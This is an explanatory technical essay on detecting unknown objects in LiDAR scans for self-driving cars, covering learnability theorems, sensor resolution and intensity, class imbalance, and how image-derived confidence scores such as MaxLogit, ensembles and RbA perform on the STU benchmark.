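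Known and unknown data overlap if some inputs could come from either. Fang and colleagues prove that the task is not learnable if the data overlap and the family of models includes one that makes no errors on the known data and one that makes none on the unknown data. The second model is easy to find, since it can call everything unknown.

Suppose that 10% of known points and 40% of unknown points lie on flat patches that look identical, and that all other points are easy to classify. If α is the share of points that are unknown, a detector that calls the flat patches known has an error of 0.4α, and one that calls them unknown has an error of 0.1(1 − α). Calling them known is better only if α is below 20%. But the training data contain no unknown points, so the algorithm can't tell whether α is above or below 20%, however many scans of known objects it gets. Either choice will give the higher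 error for some values of α.

We may well know that α is tiny on real roads. At α = 0.05%, calling the flat patches known gives an error of 0.02%, while calling them unknown gives 10%. But calling them known misses 40% of all unknown points, so a detector that minimizes this error can still be a poor safety device.

Removing the overlap does not always make the task learnable. Fang and colleagues show that if the models are fully connected networks, or use scores such as the maximum softmax probability, the task is learnable for all non-overlapping data only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital sensors produce a finite number of possible scans, but that number is so large that meeting the first condition probably helps little in practice.

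Detection is learnable with a suitable family of models if a minimum distance separates the known data from the unknown, as between photographs of objects and pictures of handwritten digits. When the two are similar, they may overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave open the question of when detection is feasible.

In their 2024 extension, Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility theorems for AUROC, which needs no threshold and does not depend on α. The difficulty therefore doesn't come only from having to choose a threshold without knowing α. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) is less pessimistic. It distinguishes uniform learnability, which roughly means that one guarantee on the amount of training data must hold for every case, from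 non-uniform learnability, in which the amount can vary between cases. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement.

Fang and colleagues discuss whole images, so applying their theorems to single points in a scan is an inference. Li and colleagues take their general definition of OOD detection from the 2022 paper, but whether the overlap theorem applies depends on what counts as the input. Overlap is almost certain if the input is a small patch, but an exact match between a known and an unknown case is much less likely if the input is the point together with the whole scan around it.

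The theorems also assume that training examples are independent, which neighbouring points are not. If the known classes overlap, no model is perfect on known data, so the proof no longer works. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection may be learnable in some such cases. The theorems therefore do not show that point-level detection is impossible, but they give a reason to doubt that more scans of ordinary traffic alone would be enough.

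### Familiar surroundings

A network can reduce the overlap by using a larger area around each point. The side of the wardrobe is easier to distinguish from a van if that area includes the rest of the wardrobe. But the larger area contains mostly road, buildings and parked cars, which can make the network more likely to predict a known label.

*Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) measured how strongly camera networks depend on context by removing objects from pictures and checking how the output changed. The segmentation of road and sidewalk was sensitive to the presence of cars. This dependence is usually useful, because cars are normally on the road, but it can be harmful when an object is unknown. If the shape around a point favours "not road" by 10 to 1 but the surroundings favour "road" by 1,000 to 1, a network that multiplied the two as if they were independent evidence would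 favour "road" by 100 to 1. Combining them this way would nearly always give the correct label in training, so training would do little to change it.

Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024) encountered a related problem with a detector for camera images, described in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*. Their method takes the features of each image patch (the numbers a network computes to describe it), adds noise, and has a second network estimate the noise. The second network trains only on known classes, so a poor estimate indicates an unknown object. But neighbouring patches are strongly correlated, and if the second network can use them, it can make a good estimate even for an unknown object. Galesso and colleagues therefore had the second network process one patch at a time. Some context remains, because the features come from a transformer, a type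 of network that mixes information from across the image.

*Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* takes the opposite approach and adds information about the road scene, on the grounds that pixel-level scoring makes too little use of it. Both approaches can be right, because knowing where the road is helps determine which strange regions matter, but filling in a region from its neighbours can hide that it is strange.

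Nekrasov and colleagues attribute many confident wrong labels on STU to the familiar surroundings of the unknown objects. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments do not isolate the effect of surroundings. One network labelled a chair "other vehicle" rather than giving it the label of the road beneath it, so the chair's shape probably played a part too. A better test would place the same chair at the same distance in several settings and compare the scores.

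### Errors in clumps

Neighbouring points have similar surroundings, so a network computes similar features for them and tends to make the same mistake on all of them. If the 3,300 false points in the invented scan were scattered at random, a program could remove most of them by discarding small groups. If they came in clumps of 50, the planner would receive 66 false objects, each with as many points as the real one. It also matters whether missed points are clumped. A recall of 95% may mean the detector misses two or three points on every object, which is harmless, or that it misses one object in twenty completely. The three usual point-level measures do not distinguish these cases.

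Averaging the scores over an object also helps less than one might hope. If m scores each have variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Averaging 50 independent scores gives a standard deviation 86% lower than that of a single score. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 10%.

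Correlation also leaves a test set with fewer independent examples than its point count suggests. In an image benchmark, each photograph is usually a separate trial. STU's test set has 8,022 scans with about 100,000 points each, but the scans come from 51 sequences on six streets. No sequence has more than nine unknown objects, so there are at most 459, and the same object appears in scan after scan. A small difference in AP between two detectors could therefore come from a handful of objects.

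### Unlabelled objects in the training scenes

The training images for a classifier are usually chosen one class at a time, so leaving out a class mostly means leaving out its pictures. The class may still appear in the background of other pictures, but it is rarely their main subject. A street scene, by contrast, usually shows several classes at once. To make motorcycles, bicycles and trains unknown in BDD-Anomaly, Hendrycks and colleagues had to remove every image that contained one of them, 810 of the original 8,000. The network therefore also lost the examples of roads, cars and pedestrians in those images.

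For STU, Nekrasov and colleagues looked through the "other object" category in their training scans and the debris and movable objects in the driving dataset nuScenes, then chose objects for the road that appeared in neither. This prevents known overlaps, but benches and bins in the training scans still affect what the network learns. The void points on a bin influence the features of nearby points, so the network learns to label the sidewalk correctly with a bin standing on it, but nothing penalises it for calling the bin a car.

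In example scans from Li and colleagues, two older scores, MaxLogit and RbA, respond to some of these unlabelled objects but fail to pick out the real hazards on the road. A few chosen scans are weak evidence, but Hendrycks and colleagues found something similar with camera images in 2019. They used the probability of the "background" class, which contains everything outside the other classes, as an OOD score. Its AUROC was 59% on StreetHazards and 70% on BDD-Anomaly, compared with 88% on both for the maximum softmax probability.

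## What does the LiDAR sensor add to the difficulty?

Camera-based detectors also face most of the problems described so far. LiDAR adds others, mainly because the sensor measures each object at so few points.

### Counting the points on a box

STU's sensor, an Ouster OS1, has 128 laser beams spread over a vertical angle of 45°, so neighbouring beams are about 0.35° apart. As the sensor turns, each beam traces a ring around the car. On an upright surface, the rings are about 6 cm apart at a distance of 10 m, 12 cm at 20 m and 31 cm at 50 m.

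The spacing along each ring depends on how many measurements the sensor takes per turn, which can be set to 512, 1,024 or 2,048 according to the data sheet from Ouster (2021). Nekrasov and colleagues don't report which setting they used. It was probably not 512, because 128 beams would then give at most 65,536 points with one echo per pulse, and their scans have about 100,000. With 1,024 measurements the horizontal spacing is also 0.35°, and with 2,048 it is half that.

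A box of width w and height h that faces the sensor at a distance d gets about

$$n \approx \frac{w\,h}{d^2\,\Delta\theta\,\Delta\varphi}$$

points, where Δθ and Δφ are the vertical and horizontal spacing in radians. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the points. The table applies the formula to a box 30 cm wide and high, first for STU's sensor and then for one with 32 evenly spaced beams over the same 45°.

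| Distance | 128 beams, 1,024 per turn | 128 beams, 2,048 per turn | 32 beams, 1,024 per turn | 32 beams, 2,048 per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 24 | 47 | 6 | 12 |
| 20 m | 6 | 12 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 50 m | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

These figures are averages, and a box that falls between two rings gets no points. With 32 beams, the rings are 51 cm apart at 20 m, so about four boxes in ten are missed. At 50 m, three in four are missed. Ouster's product page *MID-RANGE LIDAR SENSOR* lists 32-beam versions with beam spacings from 0.35° to 2.8°, so a buyer can choose denser beams in one part of the view with wider gaps elsewhere.

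A camera would capture the same box with far more pixels than the LiDAR does with points. Based on the lens angle and resolution that Nekrasov and colleagues give for STU's narrower-angle cameras, the box would cover about 2,500 pixels at 10 m and about 100 at 50 m.

The estimates for LiDAR are consistent with the counts in STU, where a typical unknown object has fewer than 50 points on average over its sequence and fewer than 300 at its peak. An object gains points as the car approaches, but only until it passes below the lowest beam, which is angled 22.5° downward. From a roof 2 m above the road, that beam reaches the asphalt 4.8 m away, and low objects closer than that are out of view. At 4.8 m, the front of the box has about 100 points at the 1,024 setting, or 200 at 2,048.

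The STU evaluation leaves out objects with fewer than five points and everything beyond 50 m. At the 1,024 setting, the box has fewer than five points beyond about 22 m, so results at longer distances come mostly from larger objects.

Even with these exclusions, scores fall steeply with distance. On STU's validation scans, LIDO, the network by Mosco and colleagues, has an AP of 44% for points 10 to 20 m away, 5.5% for 20 to 30 m and 0.02% for 40 to 50 m. A deep ensemble, which combines three separately trained networks, falls from 8.5% to 3.4% and then 0.03% over the same ranges. Some of the decline may reflect a smaller share of unknown points at those distances, since AP depends on that share. The ensemble also does worse on smaller objects. When Nekrasov and colleagues grouped the STU sequences by how many points their objects had per metre of height, its AP was 14.4% for the largest objects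 and 2.5% for the smallest.

With the same hard braking as before, a car needs about 14 m to stop from 50 km/h and about 60 m from 65 mph. A detector that works up to 20 m could be useful in a town but would be too late on a freeway.

### Rings on the road

Flat objects receive fewer points than the box because the beams meet the road at a shallow angle, which spaces the rings on the asphalt much farther apart than those on a wall. For a sensor 2 m above the road, the gap between rings is about 1.2 m at a distance of 20 m and roughly 8 m at 50 m.

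Suppose a plank 4 cm thick, 20 cm wide and 2 m long lies across the lane 20 m ahead. About half the time, a ring hits it and produces around 16 points in a single row at the 1,024 setting. Otherwise the plank gets no points. The next scan may hit a plank that the first one missed, because at 50 km/h the car travels 1.4 m between scans, which shifts the rings. But Nekrasov and colleagues trained and tested their networks on single scans, so the networks received no points from a plank that fell between two rings.

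The wide gaps also make ground removal less reliable. Nekrasov and colleagues found the ground-removal program Patchwork++ effective at short distances, but farther away, and on roads with varying slopes, it often raised false alarms or counted objects as ground. They give no error rates, but one would expect such errors when the rings are a few metres apart.

### One brightness value in place of colour

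A LiDAR scan records a cardboard box as a couple of dozen points, each with a position and one intensity value, whereas a photograph shows the box's colour and printed label. The OS1 also records near-infrared light from the surroundings, which gives a coarse black-and-white picture, but the SemanticKITTI file format stores only three coordinates and intensity for each point.

Intensity is harder to interpret than it looks. Mosco and colleagues use a simple physical model to calculate it for synthetic objects that they insert into real scans:

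$$i = \frac{\rho \cdot \max(0, -\langle \mathbf{n}, \mathbf{r} \rangle)}{d^2}$$

Here ρ is the share of light the material reflects, **n** is the direction the surface faces, **r** is the direction of the beam and d is the distance. The middle term equals 1 for a surface that faces the sensor directly and drops to 0 for one seen edge-on.

Mosco and colleagues assign a reflectivity of 0.60 to a ceramic bowl and 0.35 to a chair made of wood or plastic. By the formula, the bowl at 20 m has the same intensity as the chair at about 15 m, so the network can't identify the material from intensity alone and must also account for distance and angle. The angle can also help an upright object stand out from the road. At 20 m the beams meet the road at less than 6°, so an upright surface with the same reflectivity as the asphalt would return about ten times as much light. A plank lying flat mostly lacks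 this contrast because the beams meet its top at the same shallow angle as the road.

Real sensors deviate from the formula in different ways. A newer version of Ouster's OS1 provides calibrated reflectivity, according to its data sheet, *OS1 Mid-Range High-Resolution Imaging Lidar*. The same wall may therefore have different values in scans from two sensors.

The sensor can also miss dark objects entirely. Black tyre rubber, a common kind of debris, reflects little light. According to Ouster's 2021 data sheet, its sensor has a more than 90% chance of detecting a target in bright sun at up to 45 m if the target reflects 10% of the light, and at up to 100 m if it reflects 80%. The newer version reaches 90 m with the darker target.

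### Shadows and points in mid-air

An object blocks the beams that would have reached the road behind it. The 30 cm box at 20 m leaves a strip of road about 3.5 m long without points. The box would hide the same strip in a photograph, but the photograph would still have a value at every pixel, whereas a network that works on points in space has to handle a gap in its input. The LiDAR also measures only the side of an object that faces it, so a wardrobe may appear as one flat panel.

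These shadows are informative because a gap in the rings suggests that something is in front of it. Synthetic data that omits them is also easy to recognise. Mosco and colleagues therefore delete the real points that an inserted object would hide, and keep only the parts of the object visible to the sensor.

Edges produce errors because a laser pulse lights up a spot that can cover two surfaces at once. With the beam divergence of 0.18° listed in Ouster's 2021 data sheet, the spot is about 7 cm across at 20 m and 17 cm at 50 m. At 20 m, roughly 40% of the pulses centred on the front of the 30 cm box would also hit something beside or behind it, and at 50 m roughly 80% would. If the two surfaces are far enough apart, the sensor receives two separate echoes, and the OS1 can report the two strongest. If they are close together, the echoes overlap, and the measured distance may fall between the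 two surfaces, which leaves a point in mid-air.

The data sheet also gives a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. At 1,024 measurements per turn, that would be about 13 points per scan where there is no object. A program can discard most of them because they are isolated, but a distant unknown object may also have only a few points.

Rain adds more stray points. Tseng, Nekrasov and colleagues (2025) present scans from a rainy day in Cudal, a small town in rural Australia, in *Panoptic-CUDAL Technical Report*, and write that rain adds noise and reflections to LiDAR data. A drop near the car can send back an echo. A puddle can reflect a pulse away so that it never returns, or reflect it onto a tree, part of which then appears below the road in the scan. Tseng and colleagues don't compare their scans with a dry recording of the same streets, so their results don't show how much of the difficulty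 comes from rain and how much from unpaved roads and missing lane markings.

### Fifteen hundred wall points for every bicycle point

The known classes contain very different numbers of points, which is called class imbalance. Li and colleagues report that vegetation alone accounts for more than a quarter of all points in SemanticKITTI, while people, bicycles and traffic signs often make up less than 1% each. In nuScenes, Mosco and colleagues put the "manmade" class, which includes buildings and walls, at 15% of the points and motorcycles at 0.03%, or about 300,000 points. Bicycles make up only 0.01%, or about 100,000 points, so the network trains on about 1,500 manmade points for every bicycle point.

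Street photographs are unbalanced too, but LiDAR makes the imbalance worse for small and thin objects. A bicycle is mostly gaps, so many of the pulses sent towards it pass through to whatever is behind.

Rare classes can look unfamiliar to a network because it learns how common each class is as well as its shape. Suppose a group of points is 1,500 times more typical of a bicycle than of a manmade structure. If the network has learned from nuScenes that manmade points are about 1,500 times as common as bicycle points, it gives each class a probability of 50%. The OOD score based on the maximum softmax probability is then 0.5, although the object is an ordinary bicycle. An equally clear piece of wall would get a score close to zero.

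This matters for detection because even the rare known classes have more points than the unknown one. In the STU sequence for which Li and colleagues could count classes, people, traffic signs and bicycles make up less than 0.5% of the points. If their share were 0.4%, a scan of 100,000 points would have 400 of them and perhaps 50 on an unknown object. If half of those 400 points scored higher than the unknown object, a detector that caught the whole object would also flag those 200 points, so its precision would be at most 20%. These false alarms would also fall on the road users that a car most needs to recognise.

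Mosco and colleagues describe this pattern in their example scans, where LIDO is less certain within rare classes, at long distances and at the boundaries between classes. Like many others, they give errors on rare classes more weight in training, but this doesn't give the network more kinds of bicycle to learn from. On nuScenes scans with synthetic objects added, LIDO's IoU for bicycles is 5%, compared with 40% for a standard network, and LIDO often labels bicycles "manmade". Mosco and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning what is typical of a class from so few points. Li and colleagues built their detector around a learned correction for the class imbalance.

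Rarity is only part of the explanation. Bicyclists and motorcyclists are both rare classes, but on SemanticKITTI scans with synthetic objects, the standard network has an IoU of 90% for bicyclists and 0.1% for motorcyclists. A network can segment a class well with few points if the class has a distinctive shape, but a motorcyclist is easy to mistake for a bicyclist.

### What changes with the sensor

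A network learns what a wall looks like at a certain density of points. Suppose it uses voxels 5 cm wide and the wall is 10 m away. With 128 beams, neighbouring rings fall into adjacent or nearly adjacent voxels. With 32 beams, they are about five voxels apart, and a small convolution covers only one ring at a time. The network therefore computes different features for the same wall.

Networks already encounter some of this variation within a single scan, because distant objects have fewer points. The vertical spacing between points at 40 m with 128 beams equals the spacing at 10 m with 32 beams. But the network has learned to associate sparse points with long distances, and a sparse object nearby does not fit that pattern.

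The added training scans that raised Mask4Former-3D's panoptic quality on STU's ordinary scenes from 42.8 to 52.7 also helped a second network, Mask-PLS, which improved from 39.6 to 50.9. The results for Mask-PLS by class show where the extra data made a difference:

| Class (Mask-PLS on STU) | SemanticKITTI only | With added data |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 78.9 | 78.7 |
| Building | 55.0 | 78.8 |
| Pole | 41.5 | 56.8 |
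| Tree trunk | 1.4 | 49.9 |
| Terrain | 55.2 | 25.5 |

The published class scores for Mask4Former-3D without added data average 40.3 instead of 42.8, so one of them is probably a misprint, and Mask-PLS is the safer example. Its score for cars hardly changed and its score for terrain fell, but on tree trunks it went from failing almost completely to scoring about the same as on SemanticKITTI.

Nekrasov and colleagues call the domain shift between SemanticKITTI and STU small because the added data improved the results. Mosco and colleagues call it large and attribute it to the sensor's resolution. They appear to be right about its size, since the Mask-PLS network trained only on SemanticKITTI averages 66 on SemanticKITTI and 40 on STU over the 14 classes that occur in both tests.

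Their explanation is less certain. SemanticKITTI's sensor, a Velodyne HDL-64E, has half as many beams as STU's OS1, but they cover only about 27° and are about 0.4° apart on average, so STU's rings are only slightly closer together. The direction of the beams may matter as much. The Velodyne reaches about 2° above the horizontal and the OS1 reaches 22.5°, so STU's scans include treetops and upper floors that SemanticKITTI mostly lacks. The added data also differed in more than the sensor. Most of it came from Panoptic-CUDAL, which includes rain and country roads, and another sequence came from streets much like those in the test. A simple way to isolate the effect of density would be to delete every second ring from STU's scans and test again.

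Detection of unknown objects does not consistently improve with more LiDAR beams. Mosco and colleagues inserted synthetic objects into scans from three datasets and trained detectors separately for each dataset. When each scan contained at most one inserted object, LIDO's average precision (AP) was 6.8% with 32 beams, 4.0% with 40 and 10.6% with 64. The deep ensemble did best with 32 beams, at 18.3%. The datasets also differ in their classes and streets, which may hide any benefit from denser scans.

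### What LiDAR makes easier

A LiDAR measures distance directly. The OS1's 2021 data sheet gives an accuracy of ±3 cm on ordinary matte surfaces, which is far more accurate than a single camera's estimate at 20 m. This helps even with the plank, because a pulse that would have reached flat road at 20 m stops 40 cm sooner if it hits the top of a plank 4 cm thick. That difference is well above the measurement error, although a bump in the asphalt can have the same effect.

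A LiDAR scan records distance, so it can reveal an object's size, whereas in a photograph a nearby toy car and a distant real one can fill the same number of pixels. An object's width is the angle it spans multiplied by its distance, so five adjacent points at 20 m span roughly 60 cm, give or take one gap of 12 cm at the 1,024 setting. A network can learn that no car is 60 cm wide. Depth also separates an object from its background when both have the same colour, as with a grey box on grey asphalt.

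LiDAR supplies its own light, so it works at night. Strong sunlight can shorten its range, which is why Ouster states the brightness at which its range figures apply. Li and colleagues also list robustness to weather as a strength of LiDAR, but the rain in Cudal suggests that this robustness is only partial.

Nekrasov and colleagues compared cameras with LiDAR on STU's validation scenes. They ran camera-only detectors on the front view and scored them at the LiDAR points within it. RbA, a score that is high where the network predicts none of its known classes, had an AP of 37.1% with the camera and 1.6% on LiDAR scans of the full surroundings. The comparison is loose because the views and training data differed, but the camera seemed far ahead in 2025. A year later, Li and colleagues reached 74.2% on the same validation set with LiDAR alone, so the 2025 methods had been using only a small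 part of what the sensor measured.

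## Do the confidence scores developed for images work on LiDAR?

Most of the methods that Nekrasov and colleagues tried on STU in 2025 came from image research. They compute an OOD score from a network trained only on known classes, so they need no examples of unknown objects. Most beat guessing on LiDAR scans, but none is close to useful. The best has an AP of 5.2% and an FPR95 of 58% on STU's test scans.

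### Scores from one set of logits

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the maximum softmax probability is the same for a point whose logits are all high and a point whose logits are all low. MaxLogit keeps that information:

$$S_{\mathrm{MaxLogit}}(x) = -\max_c z_c(x)$$

MaxLogit relies on a network learning to produce a large logit when a point and its surroundings have the features of a class. An unknown object should have few of those features, so all its logits should be low. MaxLogit also tolerates confusion between similar classes. Suppose a point on a van has logits of 8 for "car", 7.9 for "other vehicle" and 1 for "road". The top probability is only 52%, which could suggest an unknown object, but the largest logit is still high at 8.

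Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the K classes:

$$S_{\mathrm{ent}}(x) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c(x) \log p_c(x)$$

Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and log K if all K classes have equal shares. If an object resembles no class, the network should divide the probability among several, and the entropy should rise. But entropy also rises for the van, an ordinary vehicle, to 0.70 out of a possible 1.10 with three classes.

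Free energy comes from energy-based models, which assign a number to each combination of input and label that is lower the better the two fit together. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the version for a classifier:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{z_c(x)/T}$$

T is the temperature, a setting that is often 1. A known object should fit at least one class well and so have low energy, while an unknown object should fit none and have high energy. At T = 1, the energy is below the MaxLogit score by at most log K, which is about 2.9 for 19 classes. When one logit is far above the rest, the two scores are almost equal.

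The table applies all three to invented points, with logits in the order "car", "other vehicle", "road". A higher score means less familiar.

| | Point on a car | Point with flat logits | Point on a chair, labelled "other vehicle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 8, 2, 1 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 1, 9, 2 |
| Top probability | 99.7% | 40% | 99.9% |
| MaxLogit | −8.0 | −1.2 | −9.0 |
| Entropy | 0.02 | 1.09 | 0.01 |
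| Free energy | −8.0 | −2.1 | −9.0 |

All three scores pick out the point with flat logits, but they rate the chair as more familiar than the real car. No formula based only on the chair's logits would help, because a real delivery van could have identical logits.

MaxLogit and energy have another weakness, which comes from the way segmentation networks usually train. The standard loss for a point whose correct class is y is

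$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{z_c}$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves this loss unchanged. Training therefore shapes the differences between logits but does not directly control their overall level, which MaxLogit and energy depend on. Familiar inputs often get higher logits, but this is a side effect of training and may not carry over to a new street or sensor. Li and colleagues cite calibration problems in raw energy values as one reason to use the difference between two energies instead.

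### Several predictions for the same point

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design that start training from different random weights. On ordinary cars and roads, all of them should learn to give the correct answer. On an unknown object, nothing in the training data determines the answer, so the networks may give different ones. One way to turn M predictions into a score is to average the probabilities and take the entropy:

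$$\bar{p}_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_c^{(m)}, \qquad S_{\mathrm{ens}} = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} \bar{p}_c \log \bar{p}_c$$

Suppose three networks classify a chair using the same three classes, and each gives one class 98% probability and the other two 1% each. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.11. If the networks each favour a different class, averaging their probabilities gives one third for each class and an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three classes. If all three favour "other vehicle", the entropy stays at 0.11. An ensemble can therefore expose a confident mistake only if its members make different mistakes. Mosco and colleagues, who built ensembles to compare with their own detector, average the logits before applying softmax. This has the same effect in the example if the three networks favour their chosen classes by equal margins.

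Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from a single network. Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training, so the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and processes the same scan many times, so M in the formula is the number of passes. This avoids training several networks, but all the passes share one set of learned weights, so they may vary less than the members of an ensemble.

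### Points that no mask covers

RbA ("rejected by all") needs a particular kind of network. Instead of computing logits for each point separately, a mask network has a fixed set of internal slots, called queries. Each query q outputs a mask $M_q(x)$, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how strongly point x belongs to its region, and a probability $P_q(c)$ for each class. A query can also choose "no object", which turns it off. The score for class c at a point adds up the contributions of all queries, and RbA combines these class scores:

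$$L_c(x) = \sum_q P_q(c)\, M_q(x), \qquad S_{\mathrm{RbA}}(x) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} \tanh L_c(x)$$

The tanh function limits how much any one class can contribute. If a "road" mask covers a point and gives it a class score of 0.92, the point's RbA score is −0.73. If no mask covers the point and its class scores add up to only 0.05, its RbA score is −0.05, close to the maximum of zero.

RbA is appealing because a mask network can leave a point unassigned to any known class. Softmax probabilities over the known classes must add up to one at each point, but masks don't have to cover every point. The method fails if a mask covers the unknown object anyway, for example because the network classifies a chair as a vehicle.

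### How these scores did on camera images

When Hendrycks and colleagues tested MaxLogit on street scenes in 2019, it had a somewhat higher AUROC than the maximum softmax probability. Nekrasov and colleagues write that MaxLogit also outperforms deep ensembles on camera images, citing earlier work rather than a comparison of their own. They count RbA, which followed in 2023, among the leading image methods.

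In a more recent test with STU's front camera, from 2025, RbA had an AP of 37.1%. UNO and Mask2Anomaly, two camera methods that train with auxiliary outliers, did no better, with APs of 37.1% and 36.4%.

RbA's FPR95 was still poor, at 75%, and Nekrasov and colleagues found higher false alarm rates than on the usual camera benchmarks. They attribute this partly to differences in labelling. The camera networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs that leaves parking lots and the backs of traffic signs unlabelled, but STU's evaluation counts both as known. A detector that responds to a parking lot therefore raises a false alarm, even though it was never trained on that class. They also mention that the camera and the LiDAR do not line up exactly near the edges of the image.

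### The STU test

For LiDAR, Nekrasov and colleagues used the mask network Mask4Former-3D throughout. They trained it on SemanticKITTI and the added scans from the type of sensor used for STU. Their ensemble has three members. For Monte Carlo dropout, they trained one network with dropout in its transformer decoder, the part that turns point features into masks and classes, and ran the decoder 50 times on each scan. MaxLogit and RbA need only one network and one pass. The test set has 51 sequences.

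| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 86.74% | 58.05% | 5.17% |
| MaxLogit | 84.53% | 81.49% | 0.95% |
| RbA | 66.38% | 100.0% | 0.81% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 61.51% | 82.37% | 0.11% |

(A void classifier, which trains on void points as examples of the unknown, has an AP of 3.92%.)

A random detector would have an AP of about 0.08%, the share of evaluated points that are unknown. According to Nekrasov and colleagues, unknown objects make up 0.03% of the points in their dataset and known classes 36.9%, and the evaluation ignores the rest. Dropout's AP is barely higher than random. MaxLogit's is about 12 times the random AP and the ensemble's about 60 times, but neither method can catch nearly all the unknown points without flagging most of the known ones.

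The ensemble's lead comes mostly from nearby objects. On STU's validation scans, its AP within 10 m is 7.6%, compared with 2.3% for MaxLogit. Between 30 and 40 m, the figures are 0.38% and 0.27%. None of the formulas uses the number of points on an object, so flat logits on a distant hedge and on an unknown object get the same score. In their review of 3D applications, Li and colleagues complain more generally that most LiDAR studies apply existing OOD methods without accounting for sparse scans and frequent occlusion.

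The ensemble is also too slow to keep up with STU's sensor, which delivers a new scan every 0.1 seconds. Mosco and colleagues measured 0.39 seconds per STU scan for a single Mask4Former-3D on a data-centre graphics card. Running three in turn took 2.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 36 m. Running them in parallel took 0.88 seconds but, in a test on another dataset, used about three times the memory.

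### Why the ensemble beat MaxLogit

MaxLogit outperforms ensembles on camera images, according to Nekrasov and colleagues, but is far behind them on STU. They attribute the ensemble's low AP to each network confidently predicting known classes for unknown objects, and its better FPR95 to disagreement between the networks. In their example scan, one network confidently labeled a chair "other vehicle", as with the invented chair in the table above. If the other two networks had labeled it "person" and "road", the disagreement would have raised the ensemble's anomaly score for the chair.

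This probably accounts for part of the result, but they didn't measure how often the networks disagree. Their comparison may also change the score along with the number of networks. Mosco and colleagues, who follow their procedure, compute the ensemble's score as an entropy, and switching from MaxLogit to entropy could matter even with a single network. While developing their own detector, LIDO, Mosco and colleagues tested two scores with the same training method. A score based on the similarity between a point's features and the typical features of each class had an AP of 4.9% on STU's validation scans. Multiplying it by the entropy raised the AP to 12.9%. LIDO's network differs from Mask4Former-3D, so the gain may not transfer, but it is large enough that some of the ensemble's lead could come from entropy alone. Calculating the entropy of each ensemble member separately would test this.

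The explanation also doesn't show why cameras should be different, since image networks can be confidently wrong too. It could account for the reversed ranking only if LiDAR networks made confident mistakes more often, or disagreed with each other more when they made them. Either is plausible. With only a couple of dozen points on an object, several known shapes may fit, and the random starting weights could determine which one a network predicts. But this is a guess until someone measures the disagreement for both sensors.

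The type of network may be another reason. Older camera methods mostly used networks that compute logits for each pixel separately. Mask networks predict masks and classes in separate steps, and Li and colleagues found that this made them difficult to adapt for OOD detection. The class score $L_c(x)$ is a sum of products of numbers between 0 and 1, so it cannot vary as freely as an ordinary logit. If MaxLogit uses the largest $L_c(x)$, it loses much of the information about the overall size of the logits that gave it an advantage over softmax.

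### Why RbA's FPR95 is 100%

On STU, as on DriveOSS, RbA catches 95% of the unknown points only by flagging 100% of the known points, as rounded in the published results. This is no better than flagging every point in the scan. At least 5% of the unknown points must therefore have scores as low as those of the most familiar known points.

RbA may still be useful at other thresholds, since its AUROC of 66% means that it ranks most pairs of known and unknown points correctly. Li and colleagues also tested the same network on SemanticKITTI's "other structure" and "other object" categories. These are easier to detect because they are much more common than STU's objects and also appear, unlabelled, in the training scans. RbA again had an FPR95 of 100%, but its AP was 55.2%, slightly above MaxLogit's 53.9%.

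One possible cause is how mask networks score points. A mask that covers an unknown object usually covers most of it, so nearly all of the object's points get low scores. If no mask covers the object, all of its points get high scores. The detector can therefore find some objects very well and miss others completely, and a few missed objects are enough to make up 5% of the unknown points.

The RbA formula may make this worse. Suppose one mask covers a chair as "car" and another covers it as "other vehicle", each with a class score of 0.92. The chair's RbA score is then −1.45, twice as far from zero as the score of a road point under a single mask, so the chair is rated more familiar than the road because the network confused two classes. The published results don't show how often this happens. Nekrasov and colleagues also left out a change to the transformer decoder from the original camera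 method, so the collapse in performance from camera to LiDAR can't be attributed to the RbA formula alone.

### The same scores on a second network

Nekrasov and colleagues obtained all their results with Mask4Former-3D. Mosco and colleagues repeated the tests with MinkowskiNet, a voxel network that computes logits directly, without masks. The table compares the two networks on STU's validation scans.

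| Method | Mask4Former-3D, AP | Mask4Former-3D, FPR95 | MinkowskiNet, AP | MinkowskiNet, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 6.94% | 37.34% | 2.72% | 29.67% |
| MaxLogit | 2.02% | 68.76% | 0.97% | 43.49% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.17% | 79.82% | 1.41% | 35.64% |
| RbA | 1.64% | 100.0% | 0.05% | 92.07% |

The ensemble comes first with both networks, so its lead over MaxLogit on STU isn't specific to Mask4Former-3D. But the gap in FPR95 is less than half as large with MinkowskiNet. The comparison between networks is imperfect because Mask4Former-3D was trained with extra scans from a sensor like STU's, while Mosco and colleagues trained their own STU detector on SemanticKITTI alone, and probably the MinkowskiNet baselines as well. The validation set is also small, with 19 sequences, and Nekrasov and colleagues write in their supplement that they evaluated only three.

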